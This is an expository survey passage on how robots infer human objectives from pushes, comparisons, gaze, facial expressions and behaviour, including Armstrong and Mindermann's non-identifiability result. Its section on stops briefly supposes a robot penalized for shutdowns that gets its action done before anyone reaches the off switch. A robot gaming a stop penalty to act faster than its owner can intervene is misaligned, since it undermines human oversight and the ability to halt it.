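Traditional controllers treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way like a spring, then returns to its planned path as soon as the owner lets go, so they have to keep holding it away from the laptop. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong, and that the robot should change its reward function during the task.

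Their robot first bends its planned path through the position it was pushed to, keeping both ends fixed. It treats the result as the path the person wants. It then adds up the features along each path and changes its weights by

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big[\Phi(\text{pushed path}) - \Phi(\text{planned path})\big]$$

where $\Phi$ stands for the feature totals and $\alpha$ is the step size. Finally, it plans a new path with the new weights.

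Suppose the robot scores paths on two features, efficiency and laptop clearance, and higher is better for both. The planned path scores (1.0, 0.2) and the pushed path scores (0.8, 0.6). The robot starts with weights of (1, 0), so it counts only efficiency. The pushed path's scores minus the planned path's are (−0.2, +0.4), so with a step size of 0.5, each push changes the weights by (−0.1, +0.2).

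| Pushes so far | Weights | Reward of planned path | Reward of pushed path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.0, 0.0) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 3 | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.82 | 0.92 |

If the owner repeats the same push, the two paths tie after the second push and the robot switches after the third. With a step size of 1.5, it would reach the same final weights after one push, but an accidental knock could then have the same effect. A real arm can also take paths between these two, so its behaviour can change more gradually. It updates at every time step during a push, so one long push counts as many short ones.

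The update rule follows from noisy rationality and two simplifications. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that the person picks a desired path $\xi_H$ with a probability proportional to

$$e^{\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi_H) \,-\, \lambda \lVert \xi_H - \xi_R \rVert^2}$$

where $\xi_R$ is the planned path and the last term is the effort of pushing. To get an actual probability, the robot would have to divide by a total over all possible paths. Bajcsy and colleagues approximate that total using only paths close to the planned one, which leaves $e^{\theta \cdot d}$ times a factor for effort, where $d$ is the feature difference. They also assume that the true weights are probably close to the starting weights $\theta_0$, following a bell curve with variance $\alpha$. The most probable weights after several pushes then maximise

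$$\sum_i \theta \cdot d_i - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta = \theta_0 + \alpha \sum_i d_i.$$

So the step size measures how unsure the robot was about its starting weights. The robot keeps only its best guess of the weights, without tracking how likely the others are. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) tested this shortcut in a simulation with two possible weights. The robot that used it lost only slightly more reward than one that tracked both possibilities (0.62 compared with 0.55 on a normalised scale).

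Because the robot changes its weights and not just its path, one correction can affect the rest of the task. If someone pushes the robot closer to one table, it will also move closer to the next. In another simulation, Losey and colleagues compared this learning robot with one that only bent its path in the direction of each push. The learning robot avoided a laptop by itself after four corrections, and it took less effort to correct.

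They also report a study in which ten people corrected a seven-jointed arm that was tilting a cup, carrying it too high or moving it over a laptop. Correcting the learning robot took significantly less force and time than correcting one that sprang back to its original path. On a seven-point scale, people rated the learning robot 5.1 for understanding what they wanted and the other robot 1.7, but they found the learning robot no more predictable. One person said that after a hard enough push it sometimes seemed to fall into another mode, which might be how the tipping point in the table appears to a user. The researchers had told everyone what to teach, and all ten had technical backgrounds.

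### Pushes that teach too much

In the worked example, the robot also lowered its weight on efficiency from 1.0 to 0.7. The owner may have wanted that, or may have had no way to move the mug off the laptop without lengthening the path. People also struggle to move a seven-jointed arm without changing something by accident, such as the tilt of the mug.

Losey and colleagues tested a simple remedy: updating only the weight of the feature that changed the most. In the example this is laptop clearance, so three pushes give weights of (1.0, 0.6). The robot still switches after the third push (1.16 against 1.12) but gives efficiency the same weight as before. They also simulated a person who wanted the cup closer to the table but tended to pull it towards their own body too. This person had to correct the robot in an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated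 one at a time.

The results with real people were less clear. Twelve participants taught the arm to carry a cup lower, and in a harder version also to hold it at a different angle. Updating one weight at a time led to fewer changes in the wrong direction than the original rule, and to a more accurate final reward when both weights started out wrong. When only the height was wrong, the robot learned the height less accurately than with the original rule. The two rules didn't differ significantly in how long or how hard people pushed.

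Both versions treat every push as separate evidence, so the robot can't recognise when a person pushes just to undo a side effect of their previous push. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) therefore has the robot reason about the connections between corrections.

The problem is bigger when no combination of the robot's features can explain the push. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* that tracking uncertainty doesn't help here. The robot calculates which of its candidate rewards is most likely to be correct, without allowing for the possibility that all of them are wrong.

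### Learning from when people step in

Someone who pushes the arm at a given moment has also chosen not to push it earlier, but the update rule doesn't account for that choice. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) turned both the timing and the content of corrections into comparisons. They used 876 corrections that 120 people made while supervising a robot arm in pick-and-place tasks.

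Each recording has three parts: what the robot did before the person stepped in, what it would have done next, and what the person had it do instead. The correction provides comparisons that rank the person's version above the robot's plan, either as a whole or at each of 30 matching points. Using the part before the correction requires an assumption about what leads people to intervene. One version assumes things look a little worse to the person at every step until they act. Another assumes things improve up to some point and then get worse.

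A small neural network learned from each set of comparisons to score the robot's behaviour, using features such as its progress towards a possible goal. It used a close relative of the Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers then tested whether the scores helped identify where the person wanted the object and predict how many seconds later the person would step in. The table gives average results from the runs they used to choose between versions. The goal error is the mismatch between the estimated and target probabilities for the goal, so zero is a perfect match.

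| Comparisons used in training | Goal error | Timing error (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Correction better than plan, as a whole | 0.70 | 1.12 |
| Correction better than plan, point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 |
| Steadily worse until the person steps in | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Better up to a peak, then worse | 0.24 | 1.11 |

The way people corrected the robot was most useful for finding the goal, while the timing of their corrections was most useful for predicting the next intervention. These two tasks roughly match the inference and coordination problems that Dragan separates. A combined model with one score for each was among the best at both tasks, though it never significantly outperformed the best single version. It also did about as well on people whose corrections weren't in the training data.

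The method assumes that people evaluate the robot's behaviour internally, but not that their corrections are ideal. That is sensible, because someone who grabs the arm above the laptop may settle for any acceptable correction. The results are also evidence against using simple weighted sums, at least for these features. Replacing the network with a weighted sum raised the goal error for the point-by-point version from 0.07 to 1.57.

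No robot has acted on these scores yet, so nobody knows whether they would reduce the number of corrections people make. The system learned from tasks whose goals the researchers already knew. Every recording in the analysis contained a correction, so the timing test measured how well the system predicts when a person will step in, but not whether someone will step in at all.

### What teachers think the robot is learning

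A person's next cue depends on what they believe the robot learned from the last one. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that people push as if the robot will understand immediately and then behave perfectly. The owner in the worked example would be disappointed twice before anything happened, and might reasonably push harder or give up.

Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed studies of people teaching robots to see how such expectations affect teaching. They started from the 195 references of an earlier article and kept 20 in which a person's actions influenced a robot during a learning interaction. They rated each system twice on a four-level scale, once for how it actually learned and once for how its learning would have appeared to the teacher. At the first level, the robot learns nothing from the interaction.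 At the second, it learns once, after all the teaching is over. At the third, it learns at intervals during the session, and at the fourth, it learns continuously.

How much a robot appeared to learn often did not match how much it learned. In some studies, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but its gaze or responses suggested that it was learning. People exaggerated their movements and adjusted their timing to help it, but this effort was wasted. A few systems did learn continuously, but they combined this with feedback from the teacher at particular moments, and Dallas and colleagues found no pure example of the highest level. The robot that appeared closest to that level had a gaze that gave the impression of learning, although its internal model never changed.

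Teachers also did worse when the robot learned only after they had finished. In one study, people who had to give all their demonstrations in advance repeated themselves, and they took longer and reported more mental effort than people whose robot learned and asked for examples along the way. In another study, the robot learned only afterwards in both conditions, but in one it changed position between demonstrations. People who taught the moving robot placed more importance on giving varied examples, and the robot performed better.

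Dallas and colleagues call their review preliminary. Many of its findings rest on one or two experiments each, and the review doesn't pool their results. Still, the review raises a difficulty for reward-rational choice. If an owner stops pushing because they wrongly believe the robot has understood, a robot that counts doing nothing as a choice will take their inaction as approval.

### Information and effort

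Jeon and colleagues suggest that the robot should ask for whichever kind of cue it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, after allowing for the burden on the person. They tested this idea, leaving out the burden, on simulated grids with three reward weights, averaging over 50 different true rewards and allowing ten requests each time. Demonstrations narrowed the possibilities quickly and then levelled off. Comparisons worked more slowly but ended up more precise. A mixture did best, with demonstrations early and comparisons later to fine-tune the result.

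This experiment counted requests rather than the time they took, and its simulated people never made mistakes. Time and mistakes both matter with a real owner. The answer to a comparison provides at most one bit of information, enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Suppose the owner is equally likely to care about the laptop or about speed, and prefers the detour by one point in the first case and the straight path by one point in the second. Their choice between the two paths provides about 0.47 bits at $\beta = 2$, but only 0.04 for a more erratic owner at $\beta = 0.5$. At least initially, the robot would need about eleven times as many answers from the more erratic owner to gain the same amount of information.

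A demonstration can provide much more than one bit of information, but the owner has to guide the arm from start to finish. A push takes a few seconds and corrects a mistake the robot is making, so it probably teaches a lot for the effort, although it often changes several features at once. Instructions take the least physical effort and can rule out many paths at once, provided the robot knows what the words refer to. Pressing the off switch is just as easy, but it delays the owner's coffee. No study described here measures all five cues on the same task with the same people, so this ranking is partly guesswork.

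### The same cues without a model of the person

A robot can also use each of these cues to train its policy directly, without inferring a reward.

| Cue | What a robot that infers a reward assumes | How a policy could use the cue directly |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The person could have shown any path and chose a good one | Copy the actions |
| Push | The bent path is better than the plan and worth the effort | Copy the corrected movement |
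| Comparison | The person usually picks the path with the higher reward | Make the preferred behaviour more likely |
| Spoken instruction | The person considered other things to say | Take the words as an input, alongside the camera images |
| Switching off | The person preferred standing still to the rest of the plan | Learn to avoid whatever came before the stop |

The direct methods don't use a choice set, so they avoid the risk of getting it wrong, but they still rely on assumptions about the person. Training a policy to copy a correction assumes that the correction was the right thing to do, which is a stronger assumption than the one Wang and Fitzgerald make. If the owner grabs the arm late, the corrected recording shows a mug that moves over the edge of the laptop and then swerves away. A policy trained on the whole recording would learn the mistake along with the recovery, so somebody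 has to cut out the part before the push, on the assumption that people step in when something has gone wrong.

Comparisons are easier to use directly. Jeon and colleagues note that much of the research on comparisons fits a policy to people's answers without recovering a reward function. That is enough if the robot keeps doing the same task in similar surroundings. As with demonstrations, a reward function is more useful when the desk changes.

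Robots now usually learn from words by the direct approach, since vision-language-action models learn from demonstrations paired with instructions. Such a model has no list of other things the owner could have said, but it can still learn that "don't go over the laptop" means "bring the mug another way" if the demonstrators took another route when they heard similar instructions.

Stops are the hardest cue to use this way. A designer could penalize the robot each time someone switches it off, but the robot could also reduce that penalty by crossing the laptop before anyone can reach the switch. Under reward-rational choice, a stop is evidence about the plan, so preventing the owner from pressing the switch would not improve the plan.

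## How gaze, gestures and facial expressions reveal a task

Before the owner pushes the arm away from the laptop, they will probably look at the laptop, and they may wince. These cues take no extra effort, because people react this way whether or not the robot can learn from it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call such reactions implicit feedback in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. They expect it to carry less information per minute than deliberate teaching, but a robot can collect it all day, even while the owner is busy.

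Most of these cues are hard to interpret because the owner doesn't mean them for the robot. An owner who frowns in the robot's direction may be frowning at an email on the laptop. A smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. People may react some time after an event, or before it if they see trouble coming, and some expressions last less than half a second. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon, who studies human feedback to robots at Yale, describes a player whose reaction to a game showed only confusion about what had just happened to her, so a system that counted the reaction as disapproval would have learned the wrong thing.

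Reward-rational choice doesn't fit such cues well because it treats behavior as a choice from a set of options, and people don't choose how to wince. Pointing is an exception because people usually do it for somebody else's benefit. It works much like a spoken instruction, and the robot's main problem is working out what the person is pointing at.

Some researchers use gaze, gestures and facial expressions to estimate explicitly what the person wants. Others use these cues as an extra input to the robot's policy or as a signal for training it.

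### Reading rewards from faces

Cui and colleagues recorded 17 people watching a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. Participants knew their pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they all had a reason to want the same thing. They were told that cameras were recording their reactions for research, but the researchers didn't mention teaching.

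The six researchers first tried to interpret the facial expressions themselves. They watched the recordings alongside a version of the game that disguised the objects, then ranked the three objects from best to worst. Random guesses would put half of all pairs in the right order. The researchers ordered about 60% correctly on average, and only the best researcher, at about 78%, did significantly better than chance.

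They then trained a small neural network to do the same job. Existing software measured the participant's head movements and facial muscles in each video frame. The network used the measurements from just before and after an event to estimate the probability of each of the three rewards. It received no information about the game, so the researchers could later use it on a different task.

One reaction is weak evidence, but the robot can combine several. There are six ways to assign the three rewards to the three objects, and the robot starts by treating them as equally likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the taxi hits a car and the network gives the viewer's grimace a 50% chance of meaning −5, 30% of meaning −1 and 20% of meaning +6. The taxi then picks up a passenger, and the network gives the viewer's half-smile 20%, 20% and 60% for the same three rewards. For each assignment,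 the robot multiplies the two matching probabilities. The correct assignment, −5 for the car and +6 for the passenger, gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The products for all six add up to 0.72, so the two ambiguous expressions raise the correct assignment's probability from 17% to 0.30 / 0.72, or about 42%.

Ten people who weren't in the training data then watched one episode each while the taxi learned from their faces. It earned more than a random policy would in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven it ended up with a reward function that leads to the best behaviour. The researchers also tested the network on a robot arm that was supposed to put only cans in a recycling bin. Fourteen of the original participants had watched recordings of the arm. The network's scores, averaged over all the viewers, ranked eight runs in roughly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0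 is chance). Nobody tested the network on new people and a new task at the same time.

The system explicitly estimates what the person wants, as probabilities over reward functions. It learns the link between facial expressions and rewards from data, without assuming why people smile or frown. The faces were the taxi's only source of information about the rewards, so chance is the right baseline for measuring how much they helped. The study didn't compare faces with a deliberate signal such as a button.

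The experiment by Cui and colleagues also made the problem easier than it would be at home. Participants sat in an isolated room with one thing to watch, whereas people in real settings, the paper notes, often attend to their own tasks. The system also ignores changes in what the viewer expects of the robot. Candon reports that a person's history with a robot is an important influence on their reactions, so the same mistake might produce a grimace on the first day and a shrug a month later. Someone who learns that the robot reads faces may also start making expressions on purpose. Cui and colleagues worry that people could manipulate a shared robot this way, such as one that moves through busy hospital corridors.

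Later studies tested the idea with larger groups and other signals. Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023) recorded 194 people playing an online game, and their results suggest that nonverbal signals can help predict which behaviour people prefer from a computer-controlled agent. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used brain signals instead of facial expressions. A simulated arm learning to move objects around obstacles did about as well with rewards decoded from brain activity as with detailed rewards written by hand.

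### Watching what the person does

Candon told AIhub that using implicit feedback alone was "just so hard", and that she now combines it with explicit feedback. *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of feedback for a robot that passes ingredients to a person making a pizza. The person gives explicit feedback by pressing one button for approval or another for disapproval. The implicit feedback comes from the person's own work on the pizza, and the robot doesn't use gaze or facial expressions.

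Their method assumes that the person has one set of preferences about the collaboration, which applies to both partners. If $\phi_H$ and $\phi_R$ are the features of the person's and the robot's actions, the rewards are

$$R_H = R_H^{\text{goal}} + \gamma\, w \cdot \phi_H \qquad\qquad R_R = R_R^{\text{goal}} + \gamma\, w \cdot \phi_R$$

The goal terms cover getting the pizza made, $\gamma$ sets how much preferences matter relative to that goal, and the weights $w$ are the same in both formulas. The robot knows everything except $w$. It assumes the person's actions follow the noisy-rational rule, so each action is evidence about $w$, and the robot can use what it learns to choose its own actions. In the desk example, an owner who always carries their cup the long way round the laptop would show the robot how to carry the mug.

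The person's actions are also informative compared with the buttons. Suppose the robot takes one of five possible actions. The method treats approval as a choice of that action over the other four, and disapproval as a choice of the other four over that one. Under a neutral set of weights, which makes all five actions equally good, approval has a probability of 1/5 and disapproval 4/5. Since no probability can exceed 1, approval can favour another set of weights over the neutral one by a factor of up to 5, and disapproval by at most 1.25. When the person picks one of five actions of their own, the calculation is the same as for approval. The robot gets evidence from the person's actions at every step, whereas earlier work by the same group suggests that people may press buttons less as a collaboration goes on.

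In simulation, combining the two kinds of feedback improved the robot's estimates of what people preferred. Candon and colleagues report only a similar trend with real users, so the benefit outside simulation is still uncertain. The robot estimates the weights during the collaboration and doesn't need a network trained on earlier participants, so every user is in effect new to it.

This is the most explicit model of a person among the systems in this section, and it can fail when its assumptions are wrong. An owner might trust their own hands enough to carry coffee straight over the laptop, but still want the robot to go around it. The method cannot represent that preference because it uses the same weights for both partners. It also assumes that people choose each action for its immediate reward. The researchers consider this reasonable for large steps such as fetching an ingredient, but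 not for tasks where the payoff comes much later.

### Which muffin?

In *EDITH*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) wanted a robot to follow requests like "give me that driver" when the speaker only glances at the screwdriver they mean. The speaker wears smart glasses that record their speech, gaze and view of the scene. The researchers first tried the simplest design, which was to train a vision-language-action model on all of this input. It mostly failed, so they split the system into two parts.

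The first part of the system is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a general-purpose vision-language model that the researchers did not train further. At regular intervals, it receives the last 120 frames from the glasses as a video, with the person's gaze marked and their words added as captions. For each request it finds, it writes a specific instruction and picks the frame in which the person's gesture or gaze is clearest. The second part is a version of π0.5 that the researchers fine-tuned on 80 to 120 demonstrations per task. It carries out the requests one at a time, using the instruction and the chosen frame. To stop it from relying on only the instruction or only the frame, the researchers blanked out the frame in a third of the training examples and made the instruction vague in another third.

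They tested the robot on three tasks:

- Serving three muffins out of six, as the person points at each.
- Putting two tumblers into different baskets, again with pointing.
- Passing a screwdriver and later a metal part to someone who is assembling a stand and only looks at what they need.

The robot completed 48.6% of trials in full and 75.9% of individual steps. An otherwise identical version without access to the glasses or the chosen frame completed fewer than 7% of trials. The cue clearly accounted for the difference, although the researchers had designed the tasks so that words alone were not enough. For example, a robot that picks three muffins at random from six gets the right set one time in 20.

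A stronger baseline, which used words alone but heard a full description of each object, completed 38.9% of trials, so pointing with vague words still did somewhat better than describing each object in full. Lee and colleagues explain that the objects looked alike, and that a robot can struggle to find a metal part of a particular length even when it knows the length. But the systems also differed in other ways, since the language policy had to handle the whole task from one instruction, while EDITH received it in steps.

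The undivided network did slightly better than the language-only systems with the view from the glasses as an extra input, when people kept looking at the object they wanted. The advantage shrank in the assembly task, where people glanced at a tool and went back to work. But the network received only the current frame, whereas the planner received the last 120. It might have done better with a longer input, so its failure doesn't show that a robot needs an explicit estimate of intent.

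EDITH explicitly represents what the person wants at the moment, but it does not model how the person makes decisions. The written instruction alone was a poor representation of what the person wanted. Removing the chosen frame from the muffin task lowered the success rate by 41.7 percentage points, partly because the planner sometimes described the wrong muffin. Replacing the person's view with the robot's camera lowered it by the same amount. The finger and the muffin line up from the person's position, but from the side the finger could be pointing at several muffins.

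A fixed rule for reading gaze did worse than the planner. The rule, adapted from an earlier system, detected when the person's eyes settled on something as they said "this" or "that". People listing several things tend to look at the next one before they finish naming the current one, so the rule often picked the wrong muffin. Its success rate fell from 22.9% to 12.5% when the person kept checking a phone between requests, while EDITH's did not fall.

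Four people tested the robot, two of whom had helped record the training data. Lee and colleagues report only the average over all four, so it isn't clear how well the robot works for newcomers. They mention failures when the glasses showed a field of view missing from the training data, and recommend recording a more varied group of people. More of the failures came from the planner, which often chose a frame slightly too early or too late when requests came in quick succession. All the requests concerned which object to move and where. A glance that means "keep away from my laptop" would be harder to interpret, because it shows which object the person means but not what the robot should do about it.

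### Training a robot to look where people look

A robot can also benefit from gaze without ever observing its user's eyes. Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, used gaze to teach a model which parts of an image matter. Robot datasets rarely include eye tracking, so they ran the training videos through a network that predicts where a person would look. They then compared this prediction with the model's attention, the weights it puts on different patches of the image as it processes the instruction. Training minimises

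$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + \lambda \sum_j G_j \log \frac{G_j}{S_j}$$

where the first term measures errors in the robot's movements, $G_j$ is the share of human gaze that falls on patch $j$, and $S_j$ is the share of the model's attention. With four patches, if people spend 70% of the time looking at a bowl and 10% on each of the others, a model that spreads its attention evenly gets a penalty of 0.45 times $\lambda$. The penalty is zero when the two match.

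On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, this raised the average success rate of π0 from 82.0% to 90.8%. With a different model, OpenVLA, the rate rose from 68.5% to 74.2%. A real arm that had to collect several cups succeeded 40% of the time instead of 30%. The gains varied widely between tasks. In the part of LIBERO that tests spatial instructions, two of the ten tasks account for over 80% of the gain, and success at taking a bowl from a drawer fell from 80% to 73.3%.

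Pani and Yang also used the same spatial tasks to check whether the gaze itself was responsible for the improvement. The ordinary model succeeded 85.9% of the time and the gaze-trained one 95.5%. Training the model to spread its attention evenly cut success to 57.1%. Gaze predictions from single images, which don't show how the action unfolds, gave 86.3%, hardly better than no gaze. Adjusting the predictor with eye-tracking recordings of real people gave 94.8%, so the artificial gaze seems to have been a good enough substitute for real gaze.

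The best value of $\lambda$ was only 0.001. At 0.01 the benefit almost disappeared, and at 10 the average over all of LIBERO fell to 41.6%. People's gaze is a useful hint about what matters, but a robot may need to look at things a person can ignore.

This method could help stop a robot from reacting to an irrelevant desk lamp. If people don't look at the lamp while they carry a mug, the training discourages the robot from relying on it. Gaze is an easy way to bring the robot's task representation closer to a human one. But the gaze predictor is a black-box human model that the designers discard after training, so the finished robot has no separate representation of a person. Nobody interacts with the robot in these tests, so the tests can't show whether it would suit a new user. The robot learns where people in general look during a task, which may differ from what a particular owner cares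 about.

### How the recording equipment changes the gaze

Pani and Yang suggest that real gaze, recorded while experts demonstrate tasks, might work better than predicted gaze. However, Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?*, found that people look at different things when they demonstrate a task through robot equipment.

Eight people moved cutlery into a cup or onto a knife rest in four ways: with their own hands, with a hand-held robot gripper, with a jointed "leader" arm that they moved directly, and with a leader arm that controlled a "follower" arm some distance away. With their own hands, they mostly looked at the object they were about to grasp or where it was going. With the follower arm, they looked at its gripper significantly more often, probably because they couldn't feel what it was doing. Another eight people did the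 task with their own hands and while wearing a headset. They watched the gripping hand more when the headset showed a robot's view from above than when it showed their own viewpoint.

The researchers tested whether this matters for learning. They trained a gaze predictor on recordings from each of the four methods and used it to process the same set of robot demonstrations, keeping the image clear around the predicted gaze and blending the rest with a distracting pattern. The table gives the success rates of the resulting policies over 16 trials each, in a familiar scene and in one with extra objects.

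| Source of the gaze | Pick, familiar | Place, familiar | Pick, extra objects | Place, extra objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 43.8% | 93.8% | 18.8% | 37.5% |
| Own hands | 75.0% | 100.0% | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Hand-held gripper | 75.0% | 31.3% | 75.0% | 18.8% |
| Leader arm | 37.5% | 62.5% | 31.3% | 50.0% |
| Leader and follower arms | 0.0% | 18.8% | 0.0% | 18.8% |

Natural gaze helped most when there were extra objects to ignore, as expected if gaze shows the robot what is relevant. Gaze from the follower arm did worst, although the robot demonstrations came from the same equipment. Ishida and colleagues suggest that looking at the gripper adds little information, because the robot already gets the gripper's position from its joints. Gaze that moves between several things may also be harder to predict.

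With 16 trials, each success or failure changes the rate by about six points, so the smaller differences mean little. The method is also harsh, because a wrong prediction hides the object the robot needs. Pani and Yang saw a milder form of this problem when blurring everything away from the predicted gaze lowered success on the spatial tasks from 85.9% to 78.5%. Badly directed gaze might do less harm through a small training penalty, but neither study tested that.

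As with Pani and Yang's robot, the policy has no separate representation of a person, and no user takes part in the tests. The demonstrators looked at the object and then at its destination more often when the researchers told them to, although those in the headset study also reported a higher workload. Ishida and colleagues don't report whether a robot learns better from gaze recorded with that instruction.

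## Whether wants can be inferred without assumptions about the person

To train the taxi's face-reading network, Cui and colleagues needed viewers whose wants they already knew. A robot bringing coffee to a new owner doesn't know what the owner wants. It has to infer from the owner's actions both what they want and how well those actions achieve it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behaviour is enough by itself to determine both.

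### The owner who wants a wet laptop

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. The robot observes only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. As a best case for the robot, they assume it already knows the full policy, which is what the person would do in every situation.

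Suppose the owner always steers the mug around the laptop. The obvious explanation is that they want the laptop dry and plan well. Now imagine a reversed planner, written $-p$, which treats every reward function as if it were its opposite, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. If someone with this planner wants the laptop wet, then

$$-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

This owner wants the laptop wet, always does the worst thing for that aim, and therefore steers the mug around the laptop. The two owners behave identically on every desk, but a robot that wants to help them should do opposite things. Other explanations fit just as well:

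| What the owner wants | How the owner acts on it | How the robot should help |
|---|---|---|
| A dry laptop | Chooses the best path | Keep the mug away from the laptop |
| A wet laptop | Chooses the worst path | Pour coffee on the laptop |
| Nothing | Makes the same movements regardless | It makes no difference |
| To make exactly these movements | Does whatever is most rewarding at that moment | No help needed |

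In fact, for any reward function at all, some planner would produce the observed behaviour.

The noisy-rational choice rule has the same problem, because changing the sign of both $\beta$ and the rewards leaves $e^{\beta r}$ unchanged. In the earlier example, an owner who cared about the laptop preferred the detour by one point, and one who cared about speed preferred the straight path by one point. Suppose the robot starts with even odds on which of these the owner cares about, and even odds on whether $\beta$ is 2 or -2. The detour then has a probability of 0.88 for an owner who cares about the laptop and chooses well ($\beta = 2$), and also for one who cares about speed and chooses badly ($\beta = -2$). It has a probability of 0.12 for the other two combinations. Even after a thousand detours, the robot still gives a 50% probability that the owner cares about the laptop.

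More varied observations can resolve some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. For example, a robot that sees what the owner does at enough different desks can narrow down how many extra metres the owner would accept to keep a laptop dry. But more desks can't distinguish a sensible owner from one who wants the opposite and always acts against their own aims, because both behave the same way at every desk. Asking doesn't help by itself either, because answering is also behaviour, and someone who always acts against their own aims could also give misleading answers.

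*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post about this result, contrasts it with physics, where it doesn't matter in practice which of two theories people use if both make identical predictions. The choice between explanations of a person's behaviour does matter, even if they make identical predictions, because a robot uses the explanation to decide what to do. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the robot does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the robot's shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible one.

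### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Preferring simple explanations would do little to help a robot rule out the reversed owner, even though that explanation sounds far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. The reversed owner can be described by the program for the sensible one with two minus signs added, so it is hardly any more complicated.

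Simplicity can even favour bad explanations. A program that contains the owner's planner and reward function can also generate the owner's behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward function. A description of the behaviour alone is therefore never much longer than the shortest full explanation. Adding "and the owner wants nothing" to that description takes only a few more characters, so this bad explanation is among the simplest.

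The sensible explanation needs more information because it must include which actions were mistakes and how large those mistakes were. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A list of their offers is enough to describe their behaviour, but an account of what they wanted must also include how much the digits distorted each offer.

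Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step informally and present it as a conjecture. Their other results depend on a "reasonable" programming language, since somebody could design one in which the correct explanation is a single character. The argument about the reversed explanation is the most secure, because it requires only a language in which a minus sign adds little to a program's length.

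### A weak assumption can be enough

The robot therefore needs an assumption about people that doesn't come from watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong. Because people often agree in these judgements, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they share such assumptions.

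The assumption can be quite weak. If the robot assumes that $\beta$ is positive, meaning that people choose better options more often than worse ones, it can rule out the reversed owner. One detour then raises the probability that the owner cares about the laptop to 0.88 at $\beta = 2$, as before. In the off-switch game, a robot needed nearly the same belief to gain anything by waiting for an answer.

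Designers can make the assumption without writing it down as a model of the person. In the taxi study, the researchers supplied it by choosing participants whose wants they knew. A network pretrained on text in which people explain each other's mistakes might learn the assumptions people share without anyone listing them, but its designers would still be assuming that those explanations are worth learning from. The theorem is about what behaviour implies, so it doesn't favour a separate module for the person over an end-to-end network.

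In principle, the missing information could also come from inside the person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and decides to call. She might want to win money and judge from the cards that she is ahead. Or she might want her opponent to win, because she is attracted to him, and judge from his confidence that he is ahead. She calls in both cases, but her reasoning differs. To tell the cases apart by her reasoning, an observer would have to know what each part of it stands for, which is far harder with a human brain than with a labelled computer program.

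A robot that imitates the owner avoids the problem because it doesn't have to choose between the explanations in the table, which all predict the same behavior. But it also copies the owner's mistakes. If the owner habitually lets the mug drip on the keyboard, the robot will too. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a reward function is often preferable when a system must outperform people, work in new environments, or be understandable.

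In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano similarly argued that inferring what a person wants would be hard even with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what they would do after any sequence of observations. The inference would still require a model of the person's mistakes. Christiano considered this model central because it determines how a robot could do better than the person it learns from, though designers often treat it as a detail, for instance by adding random noise to an ideal planner. A robot can imitate people using a model that predicts them perfectly, mistakes included, but it can't use that model alone to tell which behavior to leave out.

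### When the assumption is slightly wrong

Every practical model of people is wrong to some extent, so the next question is how much damage small errors do. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the robot's assumed planner $f$ and the person's real one $g$. With unlimited data, the robot learns a reward function $R_h$ that explains what it saw:

$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

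where $R^*$ is the true reward function. They then ask which differences between $f$ and $g$ are harmless. By their weaker standard, the learned reward must lead to the same best behaviour as the true one. By the stronger standard, it must rank all policies in the same order.

A robot that assumes perfect rationality can't tolerate any error in that assumption, even by the weaker standard. Assuming noisy rationality is much safer by that standard, because the robot still identifies the best behaviour as long as the person tries every action sometimes and takes the best ones most often, whatever the exact probabilities. By the stronger standard, though, the robot can tolerate an error only in $\beta$.

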